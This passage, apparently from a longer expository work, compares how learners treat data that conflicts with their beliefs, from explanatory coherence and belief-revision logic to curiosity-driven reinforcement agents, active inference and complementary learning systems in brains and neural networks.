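Thagard's main defence of ECHO is that a Bayesian network would require too many probabilities. His largest ECHO network, which compares Copernicus with Ptolemy, has 143 propositions. A Bayesian network for the same dispute would need 45,348 conditional probabilities, and the links in ECHO would supply only 469 of them. A Bayesian network also cannot contain cycles, so it cannot directly represent two hypotheses that support each other by jointly explaining something. Thagard concludes that probability theory is the right theory of knowledge for "Eternal Beings", but that humans need explanatory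 coherence.

This defence is stronger in some cases than in others. Eliasmith and Thagard say that a probabilistic model of the 31 propositions about light would need 184 conditional probabilities, which is not an impossible number to estimate. They answer that nobody has a principled way to find the values, and they challenge their opponents to build a workable probabilistic model of the same episode. But being easier to apply does not make ECHO accurate. Thagard accepts that ECHO may give a defective answer when all the probabilities are known, and the studies he cites in its favour compare its activations with people's confidence, not with the truth.

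Eliasmith and Thagard were answering Peter Achinstein's probabilistic account of the wave theory. Achinstein also objected that a hypothesis can explain the facts and still be false, so scientists need independent evidence for it. He thought the wave theorists had tried to provide this by arguing that light must be either a wave or a stream of particles, and then arguing that the particle theory was improbable. Eliasmith and Thagard reply that he cites no text in which the wave theorists gave inductive support for there being only two possibilities. They say the wave and particle theories were the only ones with any record of explanation, and that choosing the better one was reasonable. This fairly describes how scientists work, but it means that ECHO can only choose the best theory available, and before 1915 no adequate theory of Mercury's orbit was available.

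### Refusing an input in logic

Logicians have studied the same choice without networks or weights. The AGM theory of belief revision includes a postulate called success, which says that after a learner revises its beliefs by a new claim, it believes that claim. Sven Ove Hansson, Eduardo Fermé, John Cantwell and Marcelo Falappa dropped this requirement in 2001 in a theory of credibility-limited revision. The learner has a set of claims that it regards as credible. If K is its set of beliefs, p is the new claim, and K \* p is the result of an ordinary AGM revision, then

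K ∘ p = K \* p if p is credible, and K ∘ p = K if it is not

The theory includes no standard for judging whether a claim is credible, so coherence with existing beliefs is only one option. In this basic form, the operation shares a weakness with the coherence filter, because a learner that rejects a claim once will keep rejecting it, however often it arrives.

In 2008, Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez published an alternative called improvement operators. The learner ranks the possible states of the world by implausibility and believes whatever is true in all the states of rank 0. An improvement by p makes the states in which p is true somewhat more plausible. A single improvement may not change what the learner believes, but enough repetitions must lead it to believe p. Suppose the most plausible state in which e4 is true starts at rank 3, and each report of e4 lowers the rank of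 all such states by one relative to the others.

| Reports of e4 | Best rank with e4 true | Best rank with e4 false | The learner believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | e4 is false |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | e4 is false |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | e4 is false |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | neither |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | e4 is true |

The first two reports don't change the learner's beliefs, but they do change the ranking. In 2014, Richard Booth, Fermé, Konieczny and Pino Pérez combined the two approaches. In their version, the learner accepts a credible claim at once. It rejects a claim that is not credible for now, but the claim becomes somewhat more plausible to it.

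ECHO can restore a rejected claim when a new theory explains it, whereas an improvement operator restores it when enough reports repeat it. Repeated measurements of Mercury's orbit made astronomers surer of the 43 arcseconds, but explaining the figure took a new theory. An improvement operator also raises e4 by the same amount for each report, even when the reports share a source.

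## Curiosity systems rewarded for growing coherence

ECHO and the agents in the sprinkler simulations evaluate the data they receive. A robot exploring a building also chooses which data to collect, and each choice affects what it can learn later. Since 1990, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber and his colleagues have designed artificial agents that reward themselves for learning, so that they explore even without an assigned task. These agents look for data that they expect to fit better once they have learned more, rather than rejecting data that fits badly.

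The agents use reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns to prefer those that bring the most reward. The reward usually comes from outside the agent, for example when a robot reaches a goal. A curiosity reward is instead based on the agent's own measurements of how much it is learning.

### Reward for compression progress

*Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (Schmidhuber, 2007) describes an agent that stays in the dark, where it can predict everything it sees, and another that watches a screen of white noise, where it can predict nothing. Neither agent learns anything. Rewarding accurate predictions risks producing the first behaviour, known as the dark room problem, while rewarding surprise risks producing the second, known as the noisy television problem.

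Schmidhuber's first system was vulnerable to the noisy television problem. In 1990 he rewarded an agent in proportion to its prediction errors, on the optimistic assumption that a predictor will improve wherever its errors are large. In 1991 he began to reward improvement in the predictor instead.

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, expresses this idea in terms of description length. The agent keeps a history h of everything it has observed and done, together with a compressor, which is a program that stores the history in fewer bits by exploiting its regularities. When the agent improves its compressor, it receives

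reward = (bits the old compressor needs for h) − (bits the new compressor needs for h)

In the restaurant example, discovering that crowding and noise go together earns the learner 257 bits over a thousand evenings, minus any extra space the better model takes up. Further evenings earn nothing, because the learner cannot improve the model any more. Tosses of a fair coin also earn nothing, because no compressor can store them in less than one bit each on average. The history of an agent in a dark room already takes up almost no space, so it cannot shrink.

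The agent must test both compressors on the same history. Otherwise it could earn a reward without learning anything by walking from the noisy screen to a dark corner, where each new observation takes fewer bits to encode.

Schmidhuber defines the beauty of data as how compressible it is, and its interestingness as how fast an observer is learning to compress it. A listener should therefore choose a song whose pattern is new to her but quick to learn over one she has just heard ten times or one with a wholly unfamiliar rhythm and tonality. He extends this account to science, art and jokes. He supports these claims mostly with illustrations, and proposes experiments to test whether people feel most rewarded when their predictions improve fastest. However, he reports that curiosity rewards helped some earlier artificial systems collect external reward faster.

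### Surprise that teaches nothing

An agent can be surprised by an observation without changing its beliefs. *Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian Surprise* (2021) distinguishes two curiosity rewards, surprisal and Bayesian surprise. Surprisal is the log loss on an observation, so it is high whenever the observation is improbable. Bayesian surprise is the information the observation provides about something else, such as how the environment works. It is usually measured as the KL divergence between the agent's beliefs after and before the observation.

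If a television shows a random digit every second, the surprisal stays at 3.32 bits per digit however long an agent watches. The expected Bayesian surprise falls towards zero as the agent learns that all ten digits are equally common, so an agent rewarded for it will soon find something more rewarding to watch. In *Planning to Be Surprised*, Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011) prove a bound on expected Bayesian surprise for an agent that learns frequencies by counting. With ten possible outcomes, the information expected from the next digit is less than 0.065 bits once the agent's counts total 100, and less than 0.00065 bits once they total 10,000.

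Schmidhuber and two colleagues used this kind of reward in 1995. Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi named it Bayesian surprise in 2005 and found that it accounts for some patterns of human visual attention better than certain earlier measures.

The bound applies to the average, and individual readings can vary widely. In the simulations in *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025), surprisal and Bayesian surprise both fluctuated without a consistent trend when an explorer received no informative feedback. When the explorer kept exploiting familiar choices, cumulative Bayesian surprise made this behaviour look increasingly surprising, while measures over a rolling window made it look less so. The simulations compared the measures and do not establish how an agent rewarded by them would behave, but they suggest that a designer who wants to reward learning should not rely on a single jump in an agent's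 beliefs.

### Data that pays off later

An agent that cared only about its next reward would avoid anything it could not yet compress. Schmidhuber has the agent maximise the total curiosity reward it expects over the rest of its life:

u(t) = E[r(t+1) + r(t+2) + … + r(T) | history up to t]

Here r is the reward at each step, T is the last step of the agent's life, and E is the expected value given what the agent has observed so far.

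Suppose an agent can listen to a variation on a familiar tune, which will save it 50 bits at the next step and nothing afterwards. It could instead start on a text in an unknown script, which will save nothing for three steps but which the agent estimates it has a one-in-five chance of deciphering at the fourth, saving 1,000 bits. An agent that maximises its next reward chooses the tune, while one that maximises its total reward chooses the text, because the expected saving is 200 bits. If it later estimates its chance of success at below one in twenty, it should return to the tune. In general, Schmidhuber wants the agent to lose interest in data that seems likely to remain incompressible or that would take too much effort to compress.

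The early pages of the text are useful only if the agent still has them when it deciphers the script. Schmidhuber therefore tells designers to store the agent's entire raw history, which he calls "holy" because it is the only basis for all the agent can know. The agent chooses its actions but rejects none of the resulting observations, which is the opposite of filtering for coherence. One of his examples of compression progress is general relativity, which compactly explained recorded deviations from Newton's predictions, such as the one in Mercury's orbit.

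Schmidhuber argues that storing all sensory input is realistic. He estimates that half the capacity of a human brain could store a lifetime of sensory input at about 100,000 bits per second, comparable to a film of reasonable resolution. This estimate concerns capacity and is not evidence that brains store raw recordings.

Besides needing storage, the agent must run both compressors over its whole history to measure its progress exactly. Schmidhuber leaves open when a method that needs less computation would be accurate enough. The compressor may also take so long to improve that the reward arrives well after the action that made it possible, so the agent has to work out which action led to it. Schmidhuber describes an optimal way to choose actions under these conditions, but no computer could carry it out in finite time.

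### Coherence progress

An agent can make compression progress because new data fits its old data, or because it has found a better way to compress data it already had. Schaul, Pape and colleagues separated these two sources of reward in *Coherence Progress* (2011). They call the second "learning progress" and compare it to thinking over past experience. They isolate the first by keeping the compressor fixed and measuring how much a new observation adds to the coherence of the agent's history.

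They begin with compression similarity. If l is the length of some data after compression, the similarity of two sets of data a and b is

s(a, b) = l(a) + l(b) − l(a and b together)

In the restaurant example, the crowding and noise records for a thousand evenings each take 971 bits when compressed separately. A compressor that uses the link between them needs 1,685 bits for both together. That is 257 bits fewer than the separate total, so their similarity is 257 bits.

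The coherence of a whole history is its average similarity over the ways of dividing it into two parts:

coherence(h) = average over subsets b of s(b, the rest of h)

Coherence progress is the change when the agent adds an observation o:

progress = coherence(h with o) − coherence(h)

Schaul and colleagues also consider simpler rewards, which have the same problems as before. One is the similarity between a new observation and the history. Exact repetitions score highest, so an agent seeking this reward would keep returning to what it knows. Another is the number of extra bits needed to store the observation. This reward would lead the agent to watch the noisy television, because random data needs the most extra bits.

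Their main worked case is a series of identical strings, each n bits long and incompressible. Once the compressor has stored one copy, the others take up almost no space. If the agent divides t copies into two groups, each group compresses to n bits and so does the whole collection, so the similarity is n + n − n = n. The t copies have 2ᵗ subsets. For two of these subsets, one group is empty and the similarity is 0. The average is therefore

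coherence of t copies = (2ᵗ − 2)n / 2ᵗ = n(1 − 2¹⁻ᵗ)

With one more copy it is n(1 − 2⁻ᵗ), and subtracting gives

progress = n / 2ᵗ

The agent earns n/2 bits for the second copy, n/4 for the third, and about n/1,000 for the eleventh. It has less and less incentive to seek further copies, even though the coherence of its history stays high.

### Choosing Wikipedia articles

Schaul and colleagues tested the measure on 50 Wikipedia articles about animals and 50 about films. They chose the longest animal articles and the films with the most Oscars. A set of 40 articles can be divided in about a trillion ways, so they averaged over 200 random divisions.

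In one experiment, a program built a collection of animal articles by always adding the one that increased coherence most. It could also choose an empty article, a randomly scrambled one, or an article it already had. Starting from "Human", it picked "Chimpanzee", "Hippopotamus", "Jaguar" and "Leopard". The first few choices raised coherence much more than randomly chosen articles did. The program never chose the empty or scrambled article, and it always chose a new animal over a repeated one.

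The lack of repetitions is surprising because, by the definition of similarity, adding a second copy of "Human" to a collection containing only "Human" should raise its coherence at least as much as adding any other article. The program may have treated the collection as a set, which cannot hold duplicates, or its compressor may have failed to detect the repetition of a long text. Schaul and colleagues do not explain the result.

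In another experiment, a reader went through five articles about films, ten about animals and fifteen more about films. At each step, Schaul and colleagues calculated how interesting another film or animal article would be on average. While the history contained only films, another film article was more interesting than an animal one. After a few animal articles, the two became about equally interesting. A greedy agent could therefore keep choosing films, because the first animal article brings little reward and its value becomes clear only after the agent reads more of them.

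Schaul and colleagues suggest that their measure arguably matches what people would find interesting, but they leave comparing it with people's judgments to later work.

### Three strings that make sense only together

Delayed payoff can be much more extreme than this. In an invented example, A and B are random strings of n bits, and C is their exclusive-or, so each bit of C is 1 if the corresponding bits of A and B differ and 0 if they are the same. If A begins 0110 and B begins 0101, C begins 0011.

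Each string looks random and provides no information about either of the others alone, but any two determine the third. A compressor that can find this relation needs to store only two strings, plus a few bits for the relation, which the table omits.

| History | Stored separately | Stored together | Bits saved | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | n | n | 0 | 0 |
| A, B | 2n | 2n | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, C | 3n | 2n | n | 0.75n |

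The first two strings bring no gain, and the third saves n bits. The coherence measure of Schaul and colleagues averages the similarity between two groups over all eight ways of splitting the strings. Six splits give a similarity of n and the other two leave one group empty, so the coherence is 0.75n. Three identical strings have the same final coherence, but it rises by n/2 with the second string and n/4 with the third.

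A learner that accepts only data that raises coherence will refuse A, B and C as each arrives. Even if it starts with A, it will refuse B, and it will then refuse C because A and C are unrelated without B.

A learner that accepts anything that does not lower coherence will keep all three strings and discover the relation, but it will also keep every random string it receives. With an ideal compressor, coherence in this sense never falls, apart from small overheads, because a new observation can add connections between the parts of a history but cannot remove any. In the sprinkler simulations, however, the same lenient rule rejected a lot of data because measures such as Shogenji's can fall.

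Neither rule includes a penalty for using memory. A learner could instead accept an item only if the bits it saves make up for the bits it takes up. If it judges each item on arrival, it will refuse A and B, because each takes up n bits and saves none. It can avoid this only by estimating what may come later. Suppose it expects C to follow with probability q, and the penalty for storing one bit until then is a fraction c of the value of saving one bit. Keeping A and B then carries a penalty of 2cn and an expected gain of qn, so the learner should keep them if q is greater than 2c. If c is 0.1, C must have more than a one-in-five chance of arriving.

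| Rule | A and B | C | Unrelated random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must raise coherence | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Must not lower coherence | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Must repay its storage cost at once | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Must be expected to repay its storage cost | Accept if q > 2c | Accept if A and B are there | Refuse if nothing is likely to follow |

The last rule is the most sensible, but the learner cannot estimate q by examining A, because A looks exactly like noise. It needs other evidence, such as past experience with the source. If puzzling messages from one radio channel have often made sense later, the learner has a reason to keep the next one.

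The gain also depends on the compressor. Gzip, for example, looks for repeated sequences, so it would find no connection between A, B and C. A learner using gzip would gain nothing when C arrived, and would gain the n bits only if it later learned to look for exclusive-or relations. Schaul and colleagues would call this later gain learning progress, and it would require the learner to have kept all three strings.

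### Planning several steps ahead

Sun and colleagues worked out how an agent should explore if it wants to learn as much as possible about its environment. They measure what it learns by information gain, the KL divergence from its old beliefs to its new ones. The expected value of an action has two parts:

value of action = expected information gain now + expected value of the best plan afterwards

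This works because expected information gains are additive. Later evidence may undo what earlier evidence did, so the gains an agent has actually received are not additive. Suppose a learner gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.5. One report raises this to 0.9, and an equally reliable denial returns it to 0.5. The two gains of 0.53 and 0.74 bits total 1.27 bits, even though the learner's beliefs are the same as at the start. Similarly, in Sun and colleagues' simulation with 1,000 samples, the sum of the individual gains kept rising while the distance from the initial beliefs rose and fell.

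Planning matters when an agent has to pass through somewhere dull to reach somewhere informative. Suppose it can stay in a familiar room and gain 0.02 bits at every step, or walk down a corridor for 50 steps, learning nothing, and then gain 20 bits. Agents usually discount future rewards, multiplying them by a factor for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, staying is worth 0.2 bits and leaving about 0.1, so even an agent that plans will stay if it discounts the future this heavily. With a factor of 0.99, staying is worth 2 bits and leaving about 12, so it will leave.

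Sun and colleagues built an environment of this kind, with two groups of five states joined by a corridor of 50 states. Movement in the corridor was predictable, but the agent had to learn the probabilities of moving between states within each group. They compared four ways of exploring over 4,000 steps.

| Method | Result in a typical run |
|---|---|
| Choose actions at random | Wandered in the corridor and had difficulty crossing |
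| Learn the value of actions from past information gains | Stayed in the first group |
| Choose the action with the highest expected immediate gain | Moved back and forth between the groups |
| Plan ahead | Moved back and forth and learned the most, especially early on |

Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, stayed in the first group. Moving into the corridor soon stopped producing information, so the agent rated it below staying, although the corridor led to a second group it had never seen. The greedy method, which maximised the expected immediate gain, did cross the corridor, but it learned more slowly than the planner because it did not look further ahead. Sun and colleagues present one typical run of each method, so the comparison does not show how much the results vary.

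Exact planning quickly becomes impossible. With four actions and ten possible observations, looking ten steps ahead involves about ten thousand trillion sequences. The planner in the experiment instead calculated each plan as if its beliefs would stay fixed, then replanned after every step. Sun and colleagues prove that this approximation becomes more accurate over time in a finite environment where the agent can reach any state from any other.

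### Progress that nobody would find interesting

*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) raises two caveats about compression progress as an account of human curiosity. The first, which Looks credits to Steve Rayhawk, involves pseudorandom number generators, which are programs that turn a short random string, called a seed, into a much longer string that looks random. Suppose an agent records a million bits from such a generator and then looks up the 100-bit seed. It can replace the million bits with the seed and a short program, so it earns a reward of nearly a million bits. The agent could repeat this indefinitely, but most people would find it very dull.

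As Looks points out, the problem depends on how the agent measures compression. If the measure ignores computing time, a short program that tries every possible seed already compresses the string, so looking up the right seed brings no reward. If the measure penalizes computing time only slightly, the reward is also small. But real agents can't try every seed, and compression progress is meant for agents with limited computing power.

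The seed suddenly makes stored noise compressible, as the string C does in the exclusive-or example, so a large gain in coherence does not guarantee that the agent has learned anything useful. Looks proposes weighting compression progress by the importance of the data, so that faces and books count and pseudorandom strings do not. He admits that this makes the principle less elegant. The designer must also decide in advance what deserves attention, much as a user of ECHO decides how much each link counts.

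His second caveat concerns how people value future rewards. An exponential discounter multiplies a reward by the same factor for each unit of delay, so its preference between two rewards does not change as they get closer. Considerable evidence suggests that people and many animals discount hyperbolically instead, dividing a reward by roughly one plus the delay. Suppose a person can have a reward of 5 after ten days or 8 after eleven. At first, the values are 5/11 = 0.45 and 8/12 = 0.67, so she plans to wait for the larger reward. On the tenth day, the values are 5 and 8/2 = 4, so she takes the smaller one.

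Looks argues that such a person can't follow the best sequence for studying a painting, because she will rush to the parts that are quick to understand. He suggests that people prefer works that control the pace at which they reveal their patterns, even if another work would offer more in total. Looks reports no experiment testing this hypothesis. If he is right, people have the same difficulty with delayed rewards as a short-sighted artificial agent, even when they know waiting would be better.

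### Active inference and the dark room

The dark room is a particular challenge for active inference, the theory that perception, learning and action all serve to minimise free energy. Free energy is an upper bound on the surprisal of an agent's observations, so the theory seems to imply that an animal should find a dark, quiet room and stay there.

Tschantz, Seth and Buckley (2020), in *Learning action-oriented models through active inference*, set out the parts of the theory that answer this objection. The agent's model includes prior preferences, which take the form of expectations about what it will observe. An animal whose model gives a high probability to a blood temperature of 37 degrees will be surprised if it gets cold, and will act to warm up. The agent also values information. It chooses the action with the lowest expected free energy, which is approximately

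expected free energy = −(expected information gain) − (expected log probability of its observations under its preferences)

Suppose an animal's model gives a probability of 0.9 to finding food and 0.1 to finding none. In the dark room, it is certain to find none and has nothing to learn, so its expected free energy is −ln 0.1 = 2.30. In a meadow, it has an even chance of finding food, which gives 1.20, and it expects to gain 0.30 units of information, which lowers the total to 0.90. The animal goes to the meadow because its expected free energy is lower there.

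Whether the animal leaves the dark room depends on its preferences. An animal whose model gave darkness a probability of 0.9 would have an expected free energy of only 0.11 there, and would leave only if somewhere else offered enough information. Active inference explains why an animal with the right expectations leaves, but those expectations have to come from evolution or earlier learning. Tschantz and colleagues also acknowledge that the expectations are false as descriptions of the world. The animal expects food more often than a passive observer would find it, and acts to make the expectation come true. The resulting fit between its beliefs and observations is no evidence that the beliefs were accurate to begin with.

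*Active inference and learning* concludes from simulations that agents can form habits of seeking information only if they learn from their beliefs, including their uncertainty, and not just from the state they are in. An agent that ignores its uncertainty cannot tell when to look for more evidence.

### Trapped by data they chose themselves

Tschantz and colleagues tested what happens when an agent doesn't seek information. Their agents imitate bacteria looking for the source of a chemical. At each step, an agent observes only whether the concentration rises or falls in the direction it is facing. It can then run forwards or tumble, which turns it in a random direction. The successful strategy is to run when the concentration rises and tumble when it falls, but the agent has to learn what each action does.

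Each agent learned for 4,000 steps using one of four strategies, then took a 1,000-step test that started 400 units from the source. In the test, all agents used expected free energy to choose their actions, so any difference in results came from the models they had learned. An agent failed if it did not get at least 50 units closer to the source.

| What the agent sought while learning | Agents that failed | Accuracy of its model |
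|---|---|---|
| Preferred observations only | 36% | Lowest |
| Information only | None | Highest |
| Both | None | Intermediate |
| Nothing (random actions) | None | Highest |

Letting the agents learn for 10,000 steps did not change the results. Tschantz and colleagues examined one of the failed agents and found that its model wrongly gave tumbling a higher probability than running of keeping it facing the source. The agent therefore always tumbled and never observed the effects of running. They call this a "bad bootstrap", in which a poor early model leads the agent to collect data that keeps the model poor.

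This agent accepted every observation, with no coherence filter, and its error survived because it never made the observation that would have corrected it. The principle of total evidence does not help, since the agent uses all the evidence it has. Checking its predictions would not have revealed the problem either. In a separate test after 300 steps of learning, the agents that sought only preferred observations were the best of the four groups at predicting the results of actions they chose themselves, although their models were the least accurate overall.

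An agent that began with the same kind of mistaken belief overcame it when it also valued information. It tumbled for about 900 steps, until it had little left to learn from tumbling. It then tried running because it knew so little about it, and found that running usually kept it facing the source.

The simulated world had only two observations and two actions, and random behaviour explored it as well as a deliberate search for information did. In a larger simulated environment, agents that sought information learned considerably more accurate models than those that acted at random.

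Agents that sought both information and preferred observations learned to reach the source in the fewest steps. They did so by ignoring much of what was irrelevant to their goal, and the agent that escaped its mistaken belief stopped investigating tumbling before it had resolved all its uncertainty. This is efficient as long as the goal stays the same, but if the goal changed, the agent might need the observations it had not made.

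## Brains and networks that learn conflicting facts slowly

A brain or an artificial neural network stores many facts in the same connections, so changing those connections to record a new fact can damage old facts, a problem researchers call interference. This gives the learner a reason to be careful with data that fits badly with what it already knows, even when the data is accurate. By contrast, ECHO can add a node to its network, and Schmidhuber's curious agents can add an observation to their history, without losing anything.

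### A fast store and a slow one

In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen tried to teach a trained network something new quickly, and interference made it lose much of what it had learned before. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) proposed that mammals avoid this by having two memory systems, an idea known as complementary learning systems theory.

The fast system is the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that can record an experience that happens only once. It uses largely separate groups of neurons for different experiences, so storing a new memory barely disrupts older ones. The slow system is the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Each experience changes the connections in the neocortex only slightly, and over many experiences it learns the structure they share. The hippocampus later reactivates its recent memories, a process called replay, and the neocortex learns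 from them a little at a time, mixed with other material.

The theory grew out of studies of amnesia. McClelland, McNaughton and Lampinen (2020), in *Integration of new information in memory*, cite the patient H.M., who had extensive damage to the hippocampus on both sides of his brain. People with such damage can barely form new memories of arbitrary facts, but keep older knowledge and can still gradually learn skills and often-repeated facts.

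Brain imaging in healthy adults also gives the theory some support. In *Direct neural evidence for the contrastive roles of the complementary learning systems*, adults who had recently learned new words used both the hippocampus and language areas to recall them. Faster naming was associated with more activity in the language areas and less in the regions for memories of events. The theory predicts this shift, although a correlation does not show that replay caused it.

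Researchers disagree about whether the transfer is ever complete. *Hebbian plasticity in parallel synaptic pathways* describes rival theories in which some memories depend on the hippocampus for life. Its own model of consolidation allows both outcomes.

### How one penguin disrupts a network

The standard illustration of interference uses a small network that David Rumelhart designed to learn about two birds, two fish, two trees and two flowers. Given an item and a relation, such as "canary" and "can", it has to activate the right properties, in this case grow, move, fly and sing. The eight items and four relations make 32 examples. In *Incorporating Rapid Neocortical Learning of New Schema-Consistent Information Into Complementary Learning Systems*, McClelland (2013) trained the network by going through all 32 examples 1,000 times.

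He then added two new examples about a penguin. The first is that a penguin is a living thing, an animal and a bird, and the second is that it can grow, move and swim. Focused training presents the network with only these two examples, over and over.

1. The "is a" example pushes the penguin's connections towards the internal pattern that the network uses for birds.
2. The "can" example pushes the same connections towards the pattern for fish.
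3. The two pushes partly cancel, leaving the penguin with a pattern between the two. This pattern weakly activates both "bird" and "fish", and both "fly" and "swim".
4. To remove the remaining errors, the training algorithm changes connections that all the animals share. It strengthens "bird" as the answer to "is a" and "swim" as the answer to "can".
5. The network now tends to call the salmon a bird and to answer that the robin swims and does not fly.

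Interleaved training mixes the penguin with the 32 old examples. Whenever the shared connections drift, an example about a robin or a salmon corrects them. The network learns about the penguin more slowly but loses much less of its earlier knowledge.

A hypothetical network with three weights shows why this works. It predicts whether an animal flies by adding a weight for being a bird to a weight for the animal's species. The bird weight starts at 1 and the robin and penguin weights at 0, so the network outputs 1, meaning "flies", for both species. The correct outputs are 1 for the robin and 0 for the penguin. Each example changes the two weights it uses by a tenth of the error, and an interleaved round applies the corrections for a robin and a penguin together.

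| Rounds | Focused: penguin | Focused: robin | Interleaved: penguin | Interleaved: robin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.84 |
| 30 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

Focused training splits the correction equally between the bird weight and the penguin weight, which leaves the network with an error on robins. Interleaved training also causes this error at first, but then moves most of the correction to the penguin weight. The network ends with weights of about 0.67 for birds, 0.33 for robins and −0.67 for penguins, which give the right answer for both species.

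A cardinal, which flies like other birds, would cause no error in this network, so the network would not change. The better a new fact fits what the network has already learned, the less the network has to change to learn it. The 1995 paper mentioned this but did not explore it.

### Rats that learned in a day

In 2007 Dorothy Tse and colleagues published an experiment, described by McClelland, that seemed to contradict the theory because the neocortex in their rats learned quickly. The rats explored an arena 1.6 metres square that contained landmarks and six places where food could be hidden. In each trial, a rat tasted a flavour in a start box, then had to find more food of that flavour. Each flavour had its own location, and the rats had one trial per flavour in each daily session. They improved gradually over 16 training sessions.

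In a single later session, Tse and colleagues replaced two of the six pairs with new flavours at new locations close to the old ones. The next day, when a rat tasted a new flavour, it searched much more at the right location than elsewhere. Two days after the session, the researchers destroyed the hippocampus in some of the rats and gave the others sham operations. After recovery, the rats without a hippocampus remembered the new and original pairs as well as the other rats did. By then the memories no longer depended on the hippocampus, a change that normally takes several weeks, according to the review *Spacing Repetitions Over Long Timescales*.

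The rats still needed the fast system to learn. Those without a hippocampus failed to learn another two pairs, while the sham-operated rats succeeded. In an unfamiliar arena, even intact rats did not improve after one exposure to flavours and locations, and they learned as slowly as they had at the beginning. Tse and colleagues concluded that the rats had built a schema of the first arena, an organised body of knowledge into which new pairs could fit.

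In a second study, from 2011, the group looked for physical signs of this learning. They trained rats for six weeks and divided them into groups of seven. One group then learned two new pairs in the familiar arena, another repeated old pairs there, and a third was given six new pairs in a new arena. Some genes become active when connections between neurons change. At several sites in the neocortex, these genes were far more active in the rats given two new pairs than in the rats given six, even though there was more to learn with six.

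A later study in rats, *Astrocytes in CA1 modulate schema establishment in the hippocampal-cortical neuron network*, concludes that the binding of flavours to places moves from part of the hippocampus to the anterior cingulate cortex, and that the faster learning requires an established network in both areas.

These experiments are less informative about conflicting facts than they may seem, because the new arena was unfamiliar but didn't contradict the old one. The flavours were also arbitrary in both arenas, so a new pair "fitted" only because the rat already knew the place. Moving the food for a known flavour to a different location would have tested conflict more directly.

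### Simulating the difference

McClelland returned to Rumelhart's network to see whether it would show the same difference. He compared the penguin with a trout and a cardinal, which had the typical properties of fish and birds. He calls such items consistent with the network's schema, meaning that they fit its structure, which is a stronger condition than not contradicting it. Under focused training with the same settings as for the penguin, the network learned the trout and the cardinal quickly and with very little interference.

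A second simulation imitated the gene study. In one condition, the network learned about a trout or a cardinal while also seeing two familiar animals. In another, it learned about three impossible creatures, such as a plant that is also a fish and can sing. McClelland measured the error on the properties that mattered most, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is completely wrong. After five rounds of training, the average error had fallen from 0.81 to 0.47 for the trout and cardinal, but only from 0.862 to about 0.825 for the impossible creatures.

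The learning rate was the same throughout, so the difference had to come from what the network already knew. McClelland traced it to the connections that link each new item to the internal patterns, and measured how far successive changes in them pointed in the same direction:

efficiency = total net change / sum of the individual changes

The efficiency is 1 if a weight rises by 0.1 twice, and 0 if it rises by 0.1 and then falls by 0.1. The efficiency was 0.93 for the trout and cardinal and 0.27 for the impossible creatures, for which the weight changes mostly cancelled out.

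McClelland then froze every connection except those from the new item. After 20 rounds of training, the network's outputs for all the trout's properties were on the correct side of 0.5. For the penguin, they were not all correct even after 100 rounds. Learning about the trout only requires linking it to an existing pattern, which cannot disrupt what the network has learned about other animals, while learning about the penguin requires changing connections shared with other animals.

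The rats' new arena may have been unfamiliar rather than impossible, so McClelland also tested a completely untrained network and one with new inputs and outputs attached to the old internal layers. In both, the connections to the internal patterns changed much less than they did for the trout and cardinal. An untrained network also learns slowly at first, because it has no useful patterns through which to pass corrections back.

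The network is not a faithful model of the rats' brains. Its shared output connections changed substantially when it learned the impossible creatures, whereas the gene study suggests that an unfamiliar arena has little effect on the neocortex. A few presentations of a penguin were enough to start causing interference. McClelland therefore tried a simpler network in which unfamiliar inputs produce weak activity, which changes the connections only slightly.

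McClelland trained this network on five patterns, each a lit row in a grid of 25 squares, and then switched to columns. At first, the columns changed the network little, and it could still recognise rows. As the columns became familiar, the changes grew, and the network gradually replaced the rows with columns. The poor fit between the columns and what the network had learned only slowed the change, so repeated training could still teach it the columns, whereas a coherence filter would have rejected them permanently. The network lost the rows because it had only five internal units, and McClelland expects that a larger one could keep both.

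### Splitting an item into old and new parts

A coherence filter accepts or rejects an item as a whole, but McClelland and colleagues show that a network can learn different parts of the same item at different speeds. They used deep linear networks, which have several layers of connections but only add and multiply by weights, so the course of learning is much easier to calculate.

They start with a table of items and their properties and break it down into independent dimensions using a standard technique called singular value decomposition:

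table = Σ (strength of dimension) × (which items it applies to) × (which properties it predicts)

In an example with eight plants and animals, the strongest dimensions describe the average animal and the average plant. The next ones separate birds from fish and trees from flowers, and the weakest distinguish individual species. The network learns the strong dimensions first, much as children learn broad categories before narrow ones.

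Part of a new item lies along dimensions the network has already learned, and the rest requires a new dimension. An invented example with four properties shows this split for the penguin.

| | Wings | Flies | Fins | Swims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known birds | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Known fish | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Penguin | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Part along known dimensions | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Part that needs a new dimension | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

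The two parts add up to the penguin. The network can quickly learn the first part, which makes the penguin half bird and half fish. The second part, that this animal has wings but doesn't fly, requires gradual, interleaved learning. For a trout with the properties of known fish, the second part is zero.

This analysis also suggests a way to reduce replay. If a new item overlaps with only one branch of the hierarchy, the network can concentrate on rehearsing that branch. Learning about penguins puts knowledge of robins and salmon at risk, but not knowledge of oaks. McClelland and colleagues call this method similarity-weighted interleaved learning, and report that it integrates such items faster and with less interleaving. Their examples follow a strict hierarchy, but real knowledge often doesn't. Sex, for instance, groups animals across species, which may make it harder to tell which old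 memories need rehearsal.

### Memory for surprising events

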